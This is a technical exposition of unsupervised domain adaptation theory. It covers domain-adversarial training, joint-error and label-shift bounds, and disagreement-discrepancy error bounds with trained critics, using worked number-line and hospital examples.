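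Overlap is hard to satisfy for photographs and other inputs with many dimensions. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) gives the example of X-rays taken with different equipment. Doctors would probably give the same patient the same diagnosis from either image, so covariate shift is plausible, but the two sets of images may still not overlap. According to the paper, guarantees of consistent adaptation need either such overlap or a labelling function of known parametric form.

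When labels vary smoothly, overlap between regions can replace overlap at single points. Ben-David describes a guarantee for the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each target input the label of the closest source example. The guarantee assumes covariate shift, a lower bound C on the weight ratio of boxes, and class boundaries that mostly run through sparsely populated regions. One term of the error bound is then proportional to m^(−1/(d+1)) / C for m source examples in d dimensions, so halving that term in ten dimensions takes 2,048 times as much data.

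*Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) gives a sharper result for kernel methods, which fit smooth functions. Under a covariate shift of magnitude B, n source examples have an effective sample size of about n/B, and the method achieves the best possible rate even when B is unknown. It needs fewer target inputs when the shift is severe, because the shortage of usable source data then limits accuracy before the target sample does. In one setting with 10,000 source examples, about 22 target inputs are enough for a severe shift and about 464 for a mild one.

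*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) replaces the worst case with an average over possible tasks. It assumes that the learner knows how likely each combination of source, target and labelling function is. The best algorithm then gives each target input its most probable label given the data. In one example, the target is uniform between -1 and 1, the true threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range, and the source has a gap around 0. The lowest average target error is 0.25 if the gap runs from -1 to 1, and about 0.06 if it runs only from -1/2 to 1/2. The transfer exponent does not distinguish these cases because it is infinite for the hardest task in both.

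The same calculation makes the result for intervals less pessimistic. If the right end of the true interval is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 2, the developer's best guess is 3/2, and the average target error is 1/4. If the target labels are all 0 or all 1 with equal probability, the average error remains 1/2. The improvement comes entirely from the assumed probabilities, which the developer has to justify separately.

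Knowing how inputs relate to labels can remove the uncertainty completely. In another example from Dong and colleagues, the boundary between the classes is a line that always passes through the middle of the target inputs. The source labels show which side of the line has the label 1, and the unlabelled target inputs show where the line runs. The best algorithm makes no errors in the limit of infinite data, even though half the divergence is 1. Similarly, in the number-line example, if λ is 0 for intervals and the developer knows that half of the target labels are 1, the right end of the interval must be at 3/2.

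A developer without such knowledge may prefer an algorithm that can decline to return a rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this approach, called testable learning with distribution shift. The algorithm receives labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, and must either return a rule with low target error or reject the target sample. In the example of intervals on the number line, it would have to reject, because any rule it returned would fail on the all-0 or the all-1 target. An algorithm that always rejected would never be wrong, so a useful one must also accept samples that resemble the source. Its guarantee still needs an assumption about the target labels, because the test examines only the inputs.

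## How can training a representation destroy a shared rule?

The previous sections mostly treated the features as fixed. Many adaptation methods instead train them to make source and target inputs hard to tell apart. This reduces the divergence term of the classical bound, but it can also raise the joint error λ because the training never uses target labels.

### Domain-adversarial training

The standard example is Ganin and colleagues' domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which has three parts. A feature extractor g turns each input into a list of features, a label classifier predicts the label from those features, and a discriminator predicts from the same features whether the input came from the source or target domain.

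Each training step uses some labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs. The algorithm adjusts the label classifier to make fewer mistakes on the source labels, and the discriminator to separate the domains better. It then adjusts the feature extractor to help the label classifier and hinder the discriminator. To hinder the discriminator, it computes the change in the features that would help the discriminator and makes the opposite change, which is called gradient reversal. If training succeeds, the label classifier is accurate on the source and the discriminator does little better than guessing.

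In the earlier example, the two hospitals' scanners leave different marks. The discriminator could use these marks to identify which hospital a scan came from, so training pushes the extractor to discard them. The label classifier then has to rely on features the two sets of scans share, such as the shape of a tumour.

A later variant, the conditional domain-adversarial network (CDAN), also gives the discriminator the label classifier's predictions. The discriminator can then compare the domains class by class, for example by checking whether scans with a predicted tumour from one hospital look like those from the other.

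Both methods reduce the first two terms of the classical bound, the source error and (approximately) the divergence, but they do not control λ. Once the extractor is fixed, the network can compute only some of the rules it could before, and λ can be higher for this smaller class. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath therefore conclude in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that minimising the first two terms need not minimise the whole bound.

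### Two ways to align the number line

In the number-line example, source inputs lie between -1 and 0 with the label 1 above -1/2, and target inputs lie between 1 and 2 with the label 1 below 3/2. Zhao and colleagues align the two domains by moving the source one unit to the right and the target one unit to the left:

g(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ 0, and g(x) = x − 1 for x > 0

Both domains are now uniform between 0 and 1, but the source label is 1 above 1/2, while the target label is 1 below 1/2. The two labels are opposite at every point, so wherever a rule on these features is right in one domain, it is wrong in the other. Its two errors therefore add up to 1, so a more flexible classifier would not help. The representation has not changed any input's label, but it has raised λ from 0, its value for intervals on the original inputs, to 1.

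A developer who fits the source perfectly on these features gets every target input wrong, while the interval trained without alignment in the first section misclassified only half of them. The classical bound still holds, since its three terms, 0 + 0 + 1, add up to the true target error of 1, but the developer can estimate only the two terms that are 0.

Another map, the distance from 1/2 used in the first section, aligns the domains equally well, and with it, one threshold fits both. The table compares the two maps with the trivial representation that gives every input the same value. The label classifiers are thresholds in all three cases.

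| Features | Source error | Half the divergence | λ | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same value for every input | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Zhao and colleagues' map | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance from 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DANN's training objective rules out the first row because its source error is high, but it cannot distinguish the other two. If the target labels were reversed, the developer would have the same data, but Zhao and colleagues' map would be harmless and the distance from 1/2 would give a target error of 1.

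CDAN does not solve this problem either. The label classifier's predictions depend only on the features, so if the features have the same distribution in both domains, so do the features and predictions taken together. Giving the discriminator the predictions as well can therefore help it only while alignment is incomplete. Perfect alignment also undermines the bounds in the next section, which depend on finding a second rule that agrees with the classifier on the source and disagrees with it on the target.

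Johansson and colleagues give an example in which choosing a representation means choosing which of two numbers to keep. Each input consists of two numbers between -1 and 1, and the label is 1 when the second is positive. The two numbers always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Each number alone is uniform between -1 and 1 in both domains, so keeping either one gives perfect alignment. Either one also predicts the source labels perfectly, since the first number is negative exactly when the second is positive. On the target, a rule based on the second number is still perfect, but the source rule based on the first is always wrong. Covariate shift holds, and keeping the second number gives a perfectly aligned representation with a shared rule, but the training data do not show which number to keep.

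### Merged inputs and missing support

Zhao and colleagues' map destroys the shared rule by merging inputs that have different labels. It sends both -0.25 (labelled 1) and 1.75 (labelled 0) to 0.75. The label at 0.75 now depends on the domain, so covariate shift holds for the original inputs but fails for the features.

An invertible map never gives two different inputs the same features, so it cannot cause this failure. But it also cannot make two domains overlap if they share no inputs. Any map that aligns the number-line domains has to merge source inputs with target inputs. This does harm only when the merged inputs have different labels. The distance from 1/2, for example, sends both -0.25 and 1.25 to 0.75, which is harmless because both have the label 1.

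Johansson and colleagues replace the classical bound with one that expresses this directly. It assumes covariate shift on the original inputs and has three terms:

target error ≤ reweighted source error + lack of support + information loss

The first term gives more weight to source examples whose features are common in the target, wherever the source has enough data. The second measures how much more probability the target has than the source in regions where source features are rare. The third, the information loss, compares the classifier's true error rate on target features with the rate it would have if the labels at each feature value were distributed as in the source. Under Zhao and colleagues' map, the true rate is 1 and the other is 0, so the information loss is 1. If the map instead sends each input to its distance from 1/2, the information loss is 0.

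A developer can estimate the first two terms but not the information loss, so this bound still requires an assumption about target labels. But it changes what training should aim for, because the support term can be 0 even if the two feature distributions differ, provided that the source covers the target well enough. Further alignment then brings no benefit and may add information loss.

### When the domains have different label proportions

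Suppose half of the first hospital's scans show a disease and 90 per cent of the second's do. Doctors apply the same criteria at both hospitals, and some classifier labels every scan correctly, so λ is 0 before alignment.

Perfect alignment makes such a classifier impossible. Any classifier would receive inputs with the same distribution in both hospitals, so it would predict the disease in the same share q of scans in each. Its source error is at least |0.5 − q| and its target error at least |0.9 − q|, which add up to at least 0.4 for any q. A classifier that made no mistakes on source scans would be wrong on at least 40 per cent of target scans.

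Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind with the Jensen-Shannon distance. To compute it, take the even mixture of two distributions, average their Kullback-Leibler divergences from that mixture, and take the square root. With base-2 logarithms, the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If D_Y is the distance between the label distributions of the two domains, D_Z the distance between their feature distributions, and D_Y is at least D_Z, every rule on the features satisfies

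ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ ½ (D_Y − D_Z)²

In the hospital example, the mixture has 70 per cent positives. The two label distributions diverge from it by 0.126 and 0.168 bits. The average of these divergences is D_Y², which is 0.147. Under perfect alignment D_Z is 0, so the joint error is at least about 0.073.

This is much weaker than the 0.4 from the direct argument. Zhao and colleagues' proof also uses the fact that a classifier's error is at least the difference between the true and predicted shares of positives, which is the direct inequality. But they then take square roots to combine it with the Jensen-Shannon distance. Under perfect alignment, the direct bound is at least twice theirs.

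The direct argument also extends to partial alignment. Let π_S and π_T be the shares of positives in the two domains, and let t be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two feature distributions give to any event. The shares of positive predictions can then differ by at most t, so

ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ |π_S − π_T| − t

In the hospital example, a shared rule can therefore be perfect only if the features still differ between the hospitals by at least 0.4 on this measure. Using a separate feature extractor for each domain does not avoid the problem, and Zhao and colleagues show the same for their own bound.

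Alignment can destroy a shared rule even when both domains have the same label proportions. In the number-line example, half of each domain has the label 1, so both lower bounds are 0, but the joint error under Zhao and colleagues' map is 1.

### Experiments with digits

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four adaptation tasks among three sets of digit images with different label proportions: MNIST (handwritten digits), USPS (digits from mail) and SVHN (house numbers). In all four tasks, target accuracy peaked within ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. The decline is consistent with their theorem, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of label proportions from other ways alignment might mix up classes.

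Johansson and colleagues varied label proportions by using the full MNIST dataset as the source and MNIST with more and more digit classes removed as the target. The source covers the target completely, so ordinary training on source labels should do well. DANN's target error grew steadily as they removed classes. They repeated the test with MNIST-M, in which the digits appear over random photographs. There, DANN helped when few classes were missing, but as they removed more, it eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

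They then kept DANN's features and trained a new classifier on them with target labels. It did almost as well as a network trained entirely on labelled target data, so DANN had preserved most of the information about target labels. This does not show that λ stayed low, because the new classifier had to fit only the target. Under Zhao and colleagues' map, a threshold can also fit the target perfectly, but only by reversing the rule that fits the source.

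### Joint error on trained features

*Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* credits *Transferability vs. Discriminability* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) with the finding, mentioned in the second section, that DANN features have a much higher joint error than ResNet-50 features. Chen and colleagues analysed how feature vectors vary along different directions and found that transfer depends mainly on the few directions with the most variation. Adversarial training strengthens these directions at the expense of others that help to distinguish the classes. They therefore penalised the strongest directions during training, which improved accuracy over standard adversarial methods.

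In *Transferable Adversarial Training*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2019) estimated λ directly on the VisDA-2017 benchmark, where the source images are computer renderings of objects and the target images are photographs. For each set of features, they trained a new classifier with labels from both domains and added its errors on the two. The sum was substantially higher for features from DANN and from maximum classifier discrepancy (MCD), another adversarial method, than for features from ResNet-50. These sums are only estimates of λ because a trained classifier may miss the best shared rule.

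The methods with higher joint error were nevertheless more accurate on the target:

| Method | Estimated λ compared with ResNet-50 | Target accuracy on VisDA-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no adaptation | – | 40.2% |
| DANN | higher | 63.7% |
| MCD | higher | 69.2% |

This can happen because a good shared rule may exist without training finding it, as the first section explained. ResNet-50's features allowed a better shared rule than the aligned features did, but training on source labels did not find it. Alignment made the best shared rule worse but brought the trained rule closer to it, and on this benchmark the second effect was larger. A rise in λ therefore doesn't prove that alignment has harmed a particular model, but it does mean that the best accuracy any shared rule could reach has fallen.

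Alignment is also far from perfect in practice. Liu and colleagues estimated the divergence between webcam pictures and Amazon product photographs in the Office-31 benchmark. Half the divergence, which ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.93 for ResNet-50 features and still 0.72 for DANN features. With features that far apart, the direct lower bound would not imply any errors even if the label proportions differed by 0.4.

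These measurements date from 2019 and cover only ResNet-50 and small digit-classification networks. The size of the effect may differ in the features of much larger pre-trained models.

### Repairs and what they assume

Reweighting addresses unequal label proportions. In the hospital example, positive source scans would get the weight 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and negative ones 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the weighted source would have 90 per cent positives, like the target. Aligning the two would then no longer force any errors.

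The developer has to estimate the target proportions without target labels. Suppose a classifier predicts the disease for 90 per cent of positive source scans and 20 per cent of negative ones. If it predicts the disease for 83 per cent of target scans, the target share of positives π satisfies 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.83, so π is 0.9.

This calculation assumes that the classifier has the same error rate on positive scans in both hospitals, and likewise on negative scans. A general version of this assumption, called generalised label shift, is that for some representation, inputs with the same label have the same distribution of features in both domains. Under this assumption, the classifier's target error is at most the larger of its error rates on source positives and source negatives. If those rates are 2 and 5 per cent, the target error is at most 5 per cent, whatever the proportions of positives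 and negatives in the target domain.

In the number-line example, generalised label shift holds when the representation is the distance from 1/2 and fails when it is Zhao and colleagues' map. The classifier predicts 1 for half of each domain under both maps, so we cannot detect the failure from the estimated proportions.

Other methods try to align each class separately. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Regularized Conditional Alignment* warns that ordinary alignment may match "a natural cat to a synthetic dog". Its method uses a discriminator with two outputs per class, one for each domain, and trains the features so that target images predicted to be dogs match source images of dogs. This can correct a minority of wrong predictions if most are right, but it can make the mismatch worse if the classifier initially mistakes most target cats for dogs.

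Some researchers have put the joint error into the training objective. *A General Upper Bound for Unsupervised* (2019) proposes a bound that penalises features on which classes from the two domains mix. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* replaces λ with the current classifier's error on both domains together. Because target labels are missing, it uses the model's predictions as labels and adds their error rate to the bound. Under Zhao and colleagues' map, every prediction would be wrong, so this error rate would be 1, and the developer could not observe it without target labels.

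Liu and colleagues avoid the risk by leaving the features fixed, so λ cannot rise. They create artificial feature vectors between the domains and train only the classifier, to keep its predictions stable across these vectors. The method reached 71.9 per cent accuracy on VisDA-2017, compared with 70.0 per cent for CDAN. On Amazon reviews represented by word counts, it averaged 82.4 per cent, compared with 76.3 per cent for DANN and 76.0 per cent for a linear classifier without adaptation. The method assumes that labels rarely change along the path from one domain to the other.

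A last option is to restrict the extractor itself. Johansson and colleagues suggest training it so that the original input can be reconstructed from the features, which discourages merging. On the number line, this would not favour either map, because both merge inputs in pairs. A preference for simple functions would favour the harmless map, the distance from 1/2, because its graph turns only once, in the gap between the domains, while a continuous version of Zhao and colleagues' map has to rise, fall and rise again. But it would favour the same map if the target labels were reversed, and the classifier would then get every target input wrong.

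## Can a weaker assumption bound target error without target labels?

The classical bound holds for every rule in the class H at once, but most developers only need to know how often one trained classifier will be wrong on the target. Rosenfeld and Garg bound the target error of a single classifier and replace the low-joint-error assumption with a weaker condition. The developer trains a second rule, the critic, to agree with the classifier on the source and disagree with it on the target. The condition is that the classifier's error rises no more from source to target than it would if the critic's predictions were the true labels.

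### Disagreement discrepancy and the critic condition

The disagreement discrepancy of two rules is the rate at which they disagree on the target minus the rate at which they disagree on the source:

Δ(h, h') = ε_T(h, h') − ε_S(h, h')

It lies between -1 and 1, and half the HΔH-divergence is the largest absolute value of Δ over all pairs of rules in H.

Write ĥ for the trained classifier and y* for the true labelling function, which Rosenfeld and Garg assume both domains share. The disagreement between ĥ and y* on a domain is simply the error of ĥ there, so

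ε_T(ĥ) = ε_S(ĥ) + [ ε_T(ĥ) − ε_S(ĥ) ] = ε_S(ĥ) + Δ(ĥ, y*)

This is an identity and needs no further assumption. The developer can measure the source error, but Δ(ĥ, y*) depends on the missing target labels. The critic condition gets around this by assuming that some rule h' in H satisfies

Δ(ĥ, y*) ≤ Δ(ĥ, h')

Substituting this into the identity gives

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_S(ĥ) + max over h' in H of Δ(ĥ, h')

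The right-hand side uses no target labels, because its last term only compares the predictions of two known rules. If H contains y*, the condition holds because y* can serve as the critic. The condition is therefore a real assumption only when H does not contain y*.

### How the condition relates to joint error

Low joint error almost implies the critic condition. Let h* be the rule in H with the lowest joint error. By the triangle inequality, replacing y* with h* lowers the disagreement with ĥ on the target by at most ε_T(h*) and raises it on the source by at most ε_S(h*). Therefore

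Δ(ĥ, h*) ≥ Δ(ĥ, y*) − λ

If λ is 0, h* is a critic that satisfies the condition. If λ is 0.02, the condition may fail, but the bound is then too low by at most two percentage points. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, state the same result as a bound that needs no critic condition:

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_S(ĥ) + Δ(ĥ, h*) + λ

Although h* is unknown, its Δ is at most the largest Δ of any critic in H. If ĥ belongs to H, the resulting bound is never looser than the classical one, because the maximum is taken over single rules rather than all pairs of rules.

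Mishra and Liu then set λ to 0 because both domains share a labelling function. This step also requires the shared function to belong to H, but in the number-line example that function is not a threshold, so it is outside H.

### The number-line example

Source inputs lie between -1 and 0 and have label 1 above -1/2. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 3/2. The threshold ĥ predicts 1 above -1/2, so it makes no source errors but predicts 1 for every target input. Its target error and Δ(ĥ, y*) are therefore both 1/2.

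The rule "always 0" disagrees with ĥ on the whole target and on half of the source, so its Δ is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. No other threshold has a larger Δ, because any threshold that predicts 0 somewhere on the target disagrees with ĥ on at least half of the source. The critic condition therefore holds, and the bound is 0 + 1/2 = 1/2, which equals the true target error. The classical bound for thresholds was 3/2.

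So the condition can hold even when no rule in H fits both domains. It can also fail with the same joint error, as we can see by changing the target labels while leaving ĥ and the critics alone:

| Target labels | λ for thresholds | True target error | Bound from threshold critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 below 3/2, 0 above | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the bound falls short by 1/2, the most that λ allows. The developer has the same data in all three rows.

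With interval critics, the bound is valid in every row. The interval from -1/2 to 0 agrees with ĥ on the whole source and predicts 0 on the whole target, so its Δ is 1. But the bound is then also 1, so the developer learns nothing from it. Adding critics makes the condition easier to satisfy, and it can raise the bound but never lower it.

A different classifier can have a useful bound even with interval critics. Suppose ĥ is the interval from -1/2 to 3/2. To disagree with it on more than half of the target, another interval would have to leave out the inputs just above 1 and include some beyond 3/2. It would then contain no source inputs and disagree with ĥ on half of the source. The largest Δ and the bound are therefore both 1/2. The classical bound is at least 1 for every interval, because it has to hold for the worst one.

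### Why the true labels might satisfy the condition

Rosenfeld and Garg argue mainly that nobody chooses the true labelling function in response to the classifier, whereas the critic comes from a search for the rule that would make ĥ look worst. The condition fails only if the true function makes ĥ look worse than any rule in H that this search could find. They add that a truly worst-case labelling would give a target accuracy of exactly zero, which developers hardly ever see.

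They illustrate this with a drawing of circles and squares that a straight line has to separate. Another straight line separates source from target completely, so the divergence is at its maximum and the classical bound is vacuous. A labelling that made the classifier wrong on every target point would need a contorted boundary. The worst straight-line labelling makes it wrong on about half of them, so their bound is about 1/2. In a second drawing, the classifier's line runs differently, and a labelling with a simple boundary would make it wrong on every target point, so their bound correctly rises to 1.

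They turn the argument into a general principle. If every reasonably simple labelling function that roughly matches the source labels implies that the classifier has low target error, then the classifier is more likely to have low target error than the true labelling function is to be very complex. This is a preference for simple explanations, and it doesn't specify how likely low target error is. What counts as simple depends on H. They cite earlier work suggesting that linear rules on a network's features can be accurate even under large shifts. That work is also evidence for a small λ, so much the same findings support both assumptions.

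The number-line example shows how the principle can mislead. Only one threshold, ĥ, matches the source labels, and if it were the true rule, its target error would be 0. Someone who took "reasonably simple" to mean "a threshold" would therefore expect low target error, but the actual error is 1/2. The bound avoids this mistake because the critic does not have to match the source labels. The rule "always 0" gets half of the source wrong, and Δ subtracts that half from the rule's disagreement on the target instead of excluding the rule.

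Adding the source error to both sides of the critic condition gives the bound, so the two are equivalent apart from sampling error, as Rosenfeld and Garg point out. A reader who doubts the bound therefore has equal reason to doubt the condition. The method contributes an error bound computed without target labels and an argument that the true target error is unlikely to exceed it. Rosenfeld and Garg object to rival methods, which estimate accuracy from such things as a model's confidence, because the conditions those methods rely on are too opaque for anyone to predict when they will fail.

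### Why alignment was expected to break the condition

The critic condition is clear enough to predict at least one kind of failure. DANN and CDAN train features to defeat a discriminator, and any critic with a large Δ would provide a successful one: guess "target" when the critic and ĥ disagree, and "source" when they agree. If the two domains are equally common, its accuracy is

½ [ 1 − ε_S(ĥ, h') ] + ½ ε_T(ĥ, h') = [ 1 + Δ(ĥ, h') ] / 2

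A critic with a Δ of 0.4 would identify the domain 70 per cent of the time. If no discriminator of this form exceeds 55 per cent, no critic can have a Δ above 0.1. Adversarial training therefore lowers the bound, whether or not the target error also falls.

The harmful alignment map from the previous section is the extreme case. The features have the same distribution in both domains, so any two rules on them disagree equally often in each. Every critic, however flexible, therefore has a Δ of 0, and the bound is 0 even though the true target error is 1. If the feature is instead the distance from 1/2, every Δ is still 0, but the target error is also 0, so the bound is correct.

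Rosenfeld and Garg expected violations for this reason, and the bound did fail more often on adversarial features when they trained critics on the output scores.

The critic can use the original inputs instead of the aligned features. On the number line, suppose ĥ uses the mapped inputs and we choose the critic from intervals on the original ones. The interval from -1/2 to 3/2 then agrees with ĥ on the whole source and disagrees with it on the whole target. Its Δ is 1, so the bound is 1, which equals the true error.

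### Training the critic

Finding the critic with the largest Δ is intractable, so a developer has to use one that training can find. The trainable version of the condition therefore requires this critic, h', to satisfy Δ(ĥ, y*) ≤ Δ(ĥ, h'). This is slightly stronger than the original condition, because H may contain a good critic that training doesn't find.

The developer first freezes the trained network and takes either its features or its logits, the scores it gives each class before turning them into probabilities. The critic is a linear classifier on these numbers. On source inputs, the developer trains it with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, but with the predictions of ĥ as the labels. On target inputs, they use a loss that is low when the critic disagrees with ĥ. If ĥ predicts class y for an input and the critic's scores are s_1, ..., s_K, Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement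 loss is

log₂ [ 1 + exp( s_y − average of the other K − 1 scores ) ]

The loss is convex in the scores, which makes it easier to minimise. It is also at least 1 whenever the critic agrees with ĥ, because the highest score cannot be below the average of the others. A low average loss over the target therefore guarantees a high rate of disagreement.

An older method, by Chuang and colleagues, reverses the sign of the cross-entropy loss for agreement, so the resulting loss has no lower limit. A critic could drive it towards minus infinity by giving y an ever smaller probability on one target input, while agreeing with ĥ on all the others. Rosenfeld and Garg found much smaller discrepancies with this loss than with their own.

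They train critics with several starting points and settings, and keep the one with the largest Δ on held-out data. Choosing the maximum is cautious because, if any candidate satisfies the condition, the selected value is at least as high as that candidate's. The critic learns from predictions, so the developer uses source labels only to measure the error of ĥ.

Critics can take either features or logits as input, and using logits gives a smaller class of critics. A network may have hundreds of features but only ten logits, one for each class. If the logits are linear in the features, every linear critic on the logits is also a linear critic on the features, so the largest Δ on the logits is no higher. Rosenfeld and Garg mostly use logits, because trained networks tend to concentrate their information in about as many directions as there are classes. They also tried keeping fewer and fewer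 principal components, the directions in which the features vary most, and the bound fell until it was below the true error on many shifts.

The course of training gives some warning of this. With a rich enough set of features, the critic quickly reaches its highest agreement with ĥ on the source, while with too few features the agreement rises more slowly and less steadily. Rosenfeld and Garg's validity score divides the highest agreement by the sum of the first epoch's agreement and the size of every later change up to the peak. If agreement goes from 0.6 to 0.8, back to 0.7 and up to 0.9, the score is 0.9/(0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2), or about 0.82. A steady rise scores 1 even if it is slow, so the score detects only reversals. They found that it correlates roughly with how far the bound lies above the true error, and they describe it as the first measure they tried.

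### From samples to a guarantee

Suppose the developer has n_S held-out labelled source examples and n_T held-out target inputs. Write ε̂_S and Δ̂ for the source error and the discrepancy measured on them. Under the trainable condition, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε̂_S(ĥ) + Δ̂(ĥ, h') + √[ (n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) ]

The condition already gives ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_S(ĥ) − ε_S(ĥ, h') + ε_T(ĥ, h'), so the proof only has to account for sampling error in these three quantities. Each source example adds 1 if ĥ is wrong on it and subtracts 1 if ĥ and the critic disagree, so it contributes -1, 0 or 1. Each target input contributes 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of such bounded, independent contributions is likely to stray from its expected value. Here the chance that the true total exceeds the measured one by t or more is at most

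exp[ −2t² / (4/n_S + 1/n_T) ]

The 4 appears because source contributions span a range twice as wide, and the inequality squares the range. Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for t gives the square-root term.

Suppose ĥ has a measured source error of 0.05, the critic's measured Δ is 0.20, both samples contain 10,000 examples and δ is 0.01. The square-root term is then 0.034, so the target error is at most about 0.28. The corresponding term in the classical bound was 0.68 for linear classifiers on 1,000 features, even with a million inputs per domain. The term is smaller here because the held-out data are used to test only two fixed rules. It is still large when the target sample is small. Some of Rosenfeld and Garg's test shifts have as few as 68 target examples, which makes the term at least 0.18 however much source data there is.

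Target labels, if they arrive later, allow a test of the condition itself. Rosenfeld and Garg show that if the measured target error satisfies

ε̂_T(ĥ) ≤ ε̂_S(ĥ) + Δ̂(ĥ, h') − √[ 2(n_S + n_T) log(1/δ) / (n_S n_T) ]

then either the condition holds or the samples were so unrepresentative that the chance of drawing them was at most δ. The proof is the earlier one in reverse, with a slightly larger sample term because the target error is now also a measurement. In the worked case with δ at one in a million, the square root is 0.074. A measured target error below about 0.18 therefore certifies the condition.

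By the same inequality, a measured error above about 0.32 would refute the condition at the same level of confidence. A measured error between the two thresholds is inconclusive, although more data would narrow the gap. The certificate comes too late to help with the current shift, because the developer has already measured the target error directly by then. But it adds to a record of how often the condition has held on past shifts, which is evidence about the next one.

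### Losses that stop short of the best critic

If training returns a critic with too small a Δ, the bound looks tighter but may be false. Marchant and colleagues proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that, with more than two classes, the earlier losses can cause this even with unlimited data and unrestricted critics. A Bayes consistent loss avoids the problem because minimising it always leads to the largest possible Δ.

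If the critic disagrees with ĥ's predicted class y at an input x, Δ gains p_T(x) and loses p_S(x), the probabilities of x in the target and source domains. The best unrestricted critic therefore disagrees with ĥ where p_T > p_S and agrees where p_T < p_S. Training instead minimises, at each x, p_S times the cross-entropy plus p_T times the disagreement loss.

Start with equal scores for all K classes. With natural logarithms, raising the score of y reduces the cross-entropy at a rate of (K − 1)/K and increases Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement loss at a rate of 1/2. The trained critic therefore agrees with ĥ whenever

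p_S / p_T > K / (2K − 2)

With two classes the right-hand side is 1, as it should be, but with more classes it is below 1, so the critic agrees with ĥ at some inputs where disagreeing would have raised Δ. Marchant and colleagues found the same fault in a loss that Ginsberg and colleagues had used to detect harmful shifts. That loss averages the cross-entropy over all classes other than y. The table gives the ratio p_S/p_T at which the critic switches from disagreeing to agreeing.

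| Disagreement loss | 3 classes | 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct switching point | 1 | 1 |
| Rosenfeld and Garg | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Ginsberg and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.11 |

For example, suppose there are ten classes and a region contains 90 per cent of the target but only 54 per cent of the source. A critic that disagrees with ĥ throughout the region and nowhere else has a Δ of 0.36. If the ratio p_S/p_T is 0.6 everywhere in the region, the critic that minimises Rosenfeld and Garg's loss agrees with ĥ everywhere and has a Δ of 0. For unrestricted critics and K classes, this shortfall in Δ is at most (K − 2)/(2K − 2), which is a quarter for three classes and just under a half for very many. If the domains do not overlap, p_S is 0 at every target input and there is no shortfall.

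The result also depends on how the two losses are scaled. The original definition uses a base-2 logarithm, which, paired with ordinary cross-entropy, puts the switch for ten classes at 0.80 instead of 0.56. Multiplying the natural-log version by 2(K − 1)/K would put the switch at exactly 1.

Marchant and colleagues propose a different loss. If q is the probability that the critic gives to class y, the loss is −log(1 − q). Training then minimises −p_S log q − p_T log(1 − q), and the minimum is at

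q = p_S / (p_S + p_T)

This is below 1/2 exactly when p_T is larger than p_S. They claim that the loss is Bayes consistent for any number of classes, but the proof assumes that the critic disagrees with ĥ whenever q is below 1/2, which is true only for two classes. With three classes and p_T equal to 1.5 times p_S, q is 0.4. The loss does not determine how the other 0.6 is divided, so it is still at its minimum if each of the other two classes gets 0.3. But y is then the critic's top prediction, so the critic agrees with ĥ where it should disagree. Defining disagreement as q below 1/2 would fix this problem.

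The formula is also older than the paper. Rosenfeld and Garg had compared their loss with one from Pagliardini and colleagues, log[1 + exp(s_y) / Σ exp(s_c)], where the sum runs over the classes other than y. The expression inside the logarithm equals 1/(1 − q), so this loss is identical to −log(1 − q). Rosenfeld and Garg rejected it because it is not convex and can be low even when the critic agrees with ĥ. Their own loss also gave a somewhat higher average Δ. Marchant and colleagues reused their code and found that −log(1 − q) gave the larger Δ in almost 80 per cent of cases. An average and a count of wins can favour different losses, particularly since Rosenfeld and Garg noticed that the rival loss did very well on some shifts. They suggest training critics with both losses, choosing between them on one part of the held-out data and measuring Δ on the rest.

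### Discounting disagreement where the domains overlap

Mishra and Liu worry about the opposite error, a critic that disagrees with ĥ more than necessary. Where source and target overlap, the source loss favours agreement with ĥ and the target loss favours disagreement, sometimes on the same inputs. If p_S and p_T are equal there, agreeing and disagreeing give the same Δ, so the objective does not favour either. They report that the critic typically agrees with ĥ in the overlap a little less than it could have.

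They therefore leave the overlap out of the discrepancy. The overlap is the set of inputs whose probability density exceeds a chosen level in both domains. Overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD) is the disagreement on target inputs outside the overlap minus the disagreement on source inputs outside it. ODD replaces Δ in the bound, and the sample term stays the same.

This requires two assumptions. The first is the critic condition, restricted to inputs outside the overlap. The second is that ĥ's errors inside the overlap contribute no more to its target error than to its source error. The rationale for the second is that ĥ was trained on many source examples there and should have learned their labels well. In Mishra and Liu's experiments with randomly generated data, the difference between the two contributions stayed close to zero.

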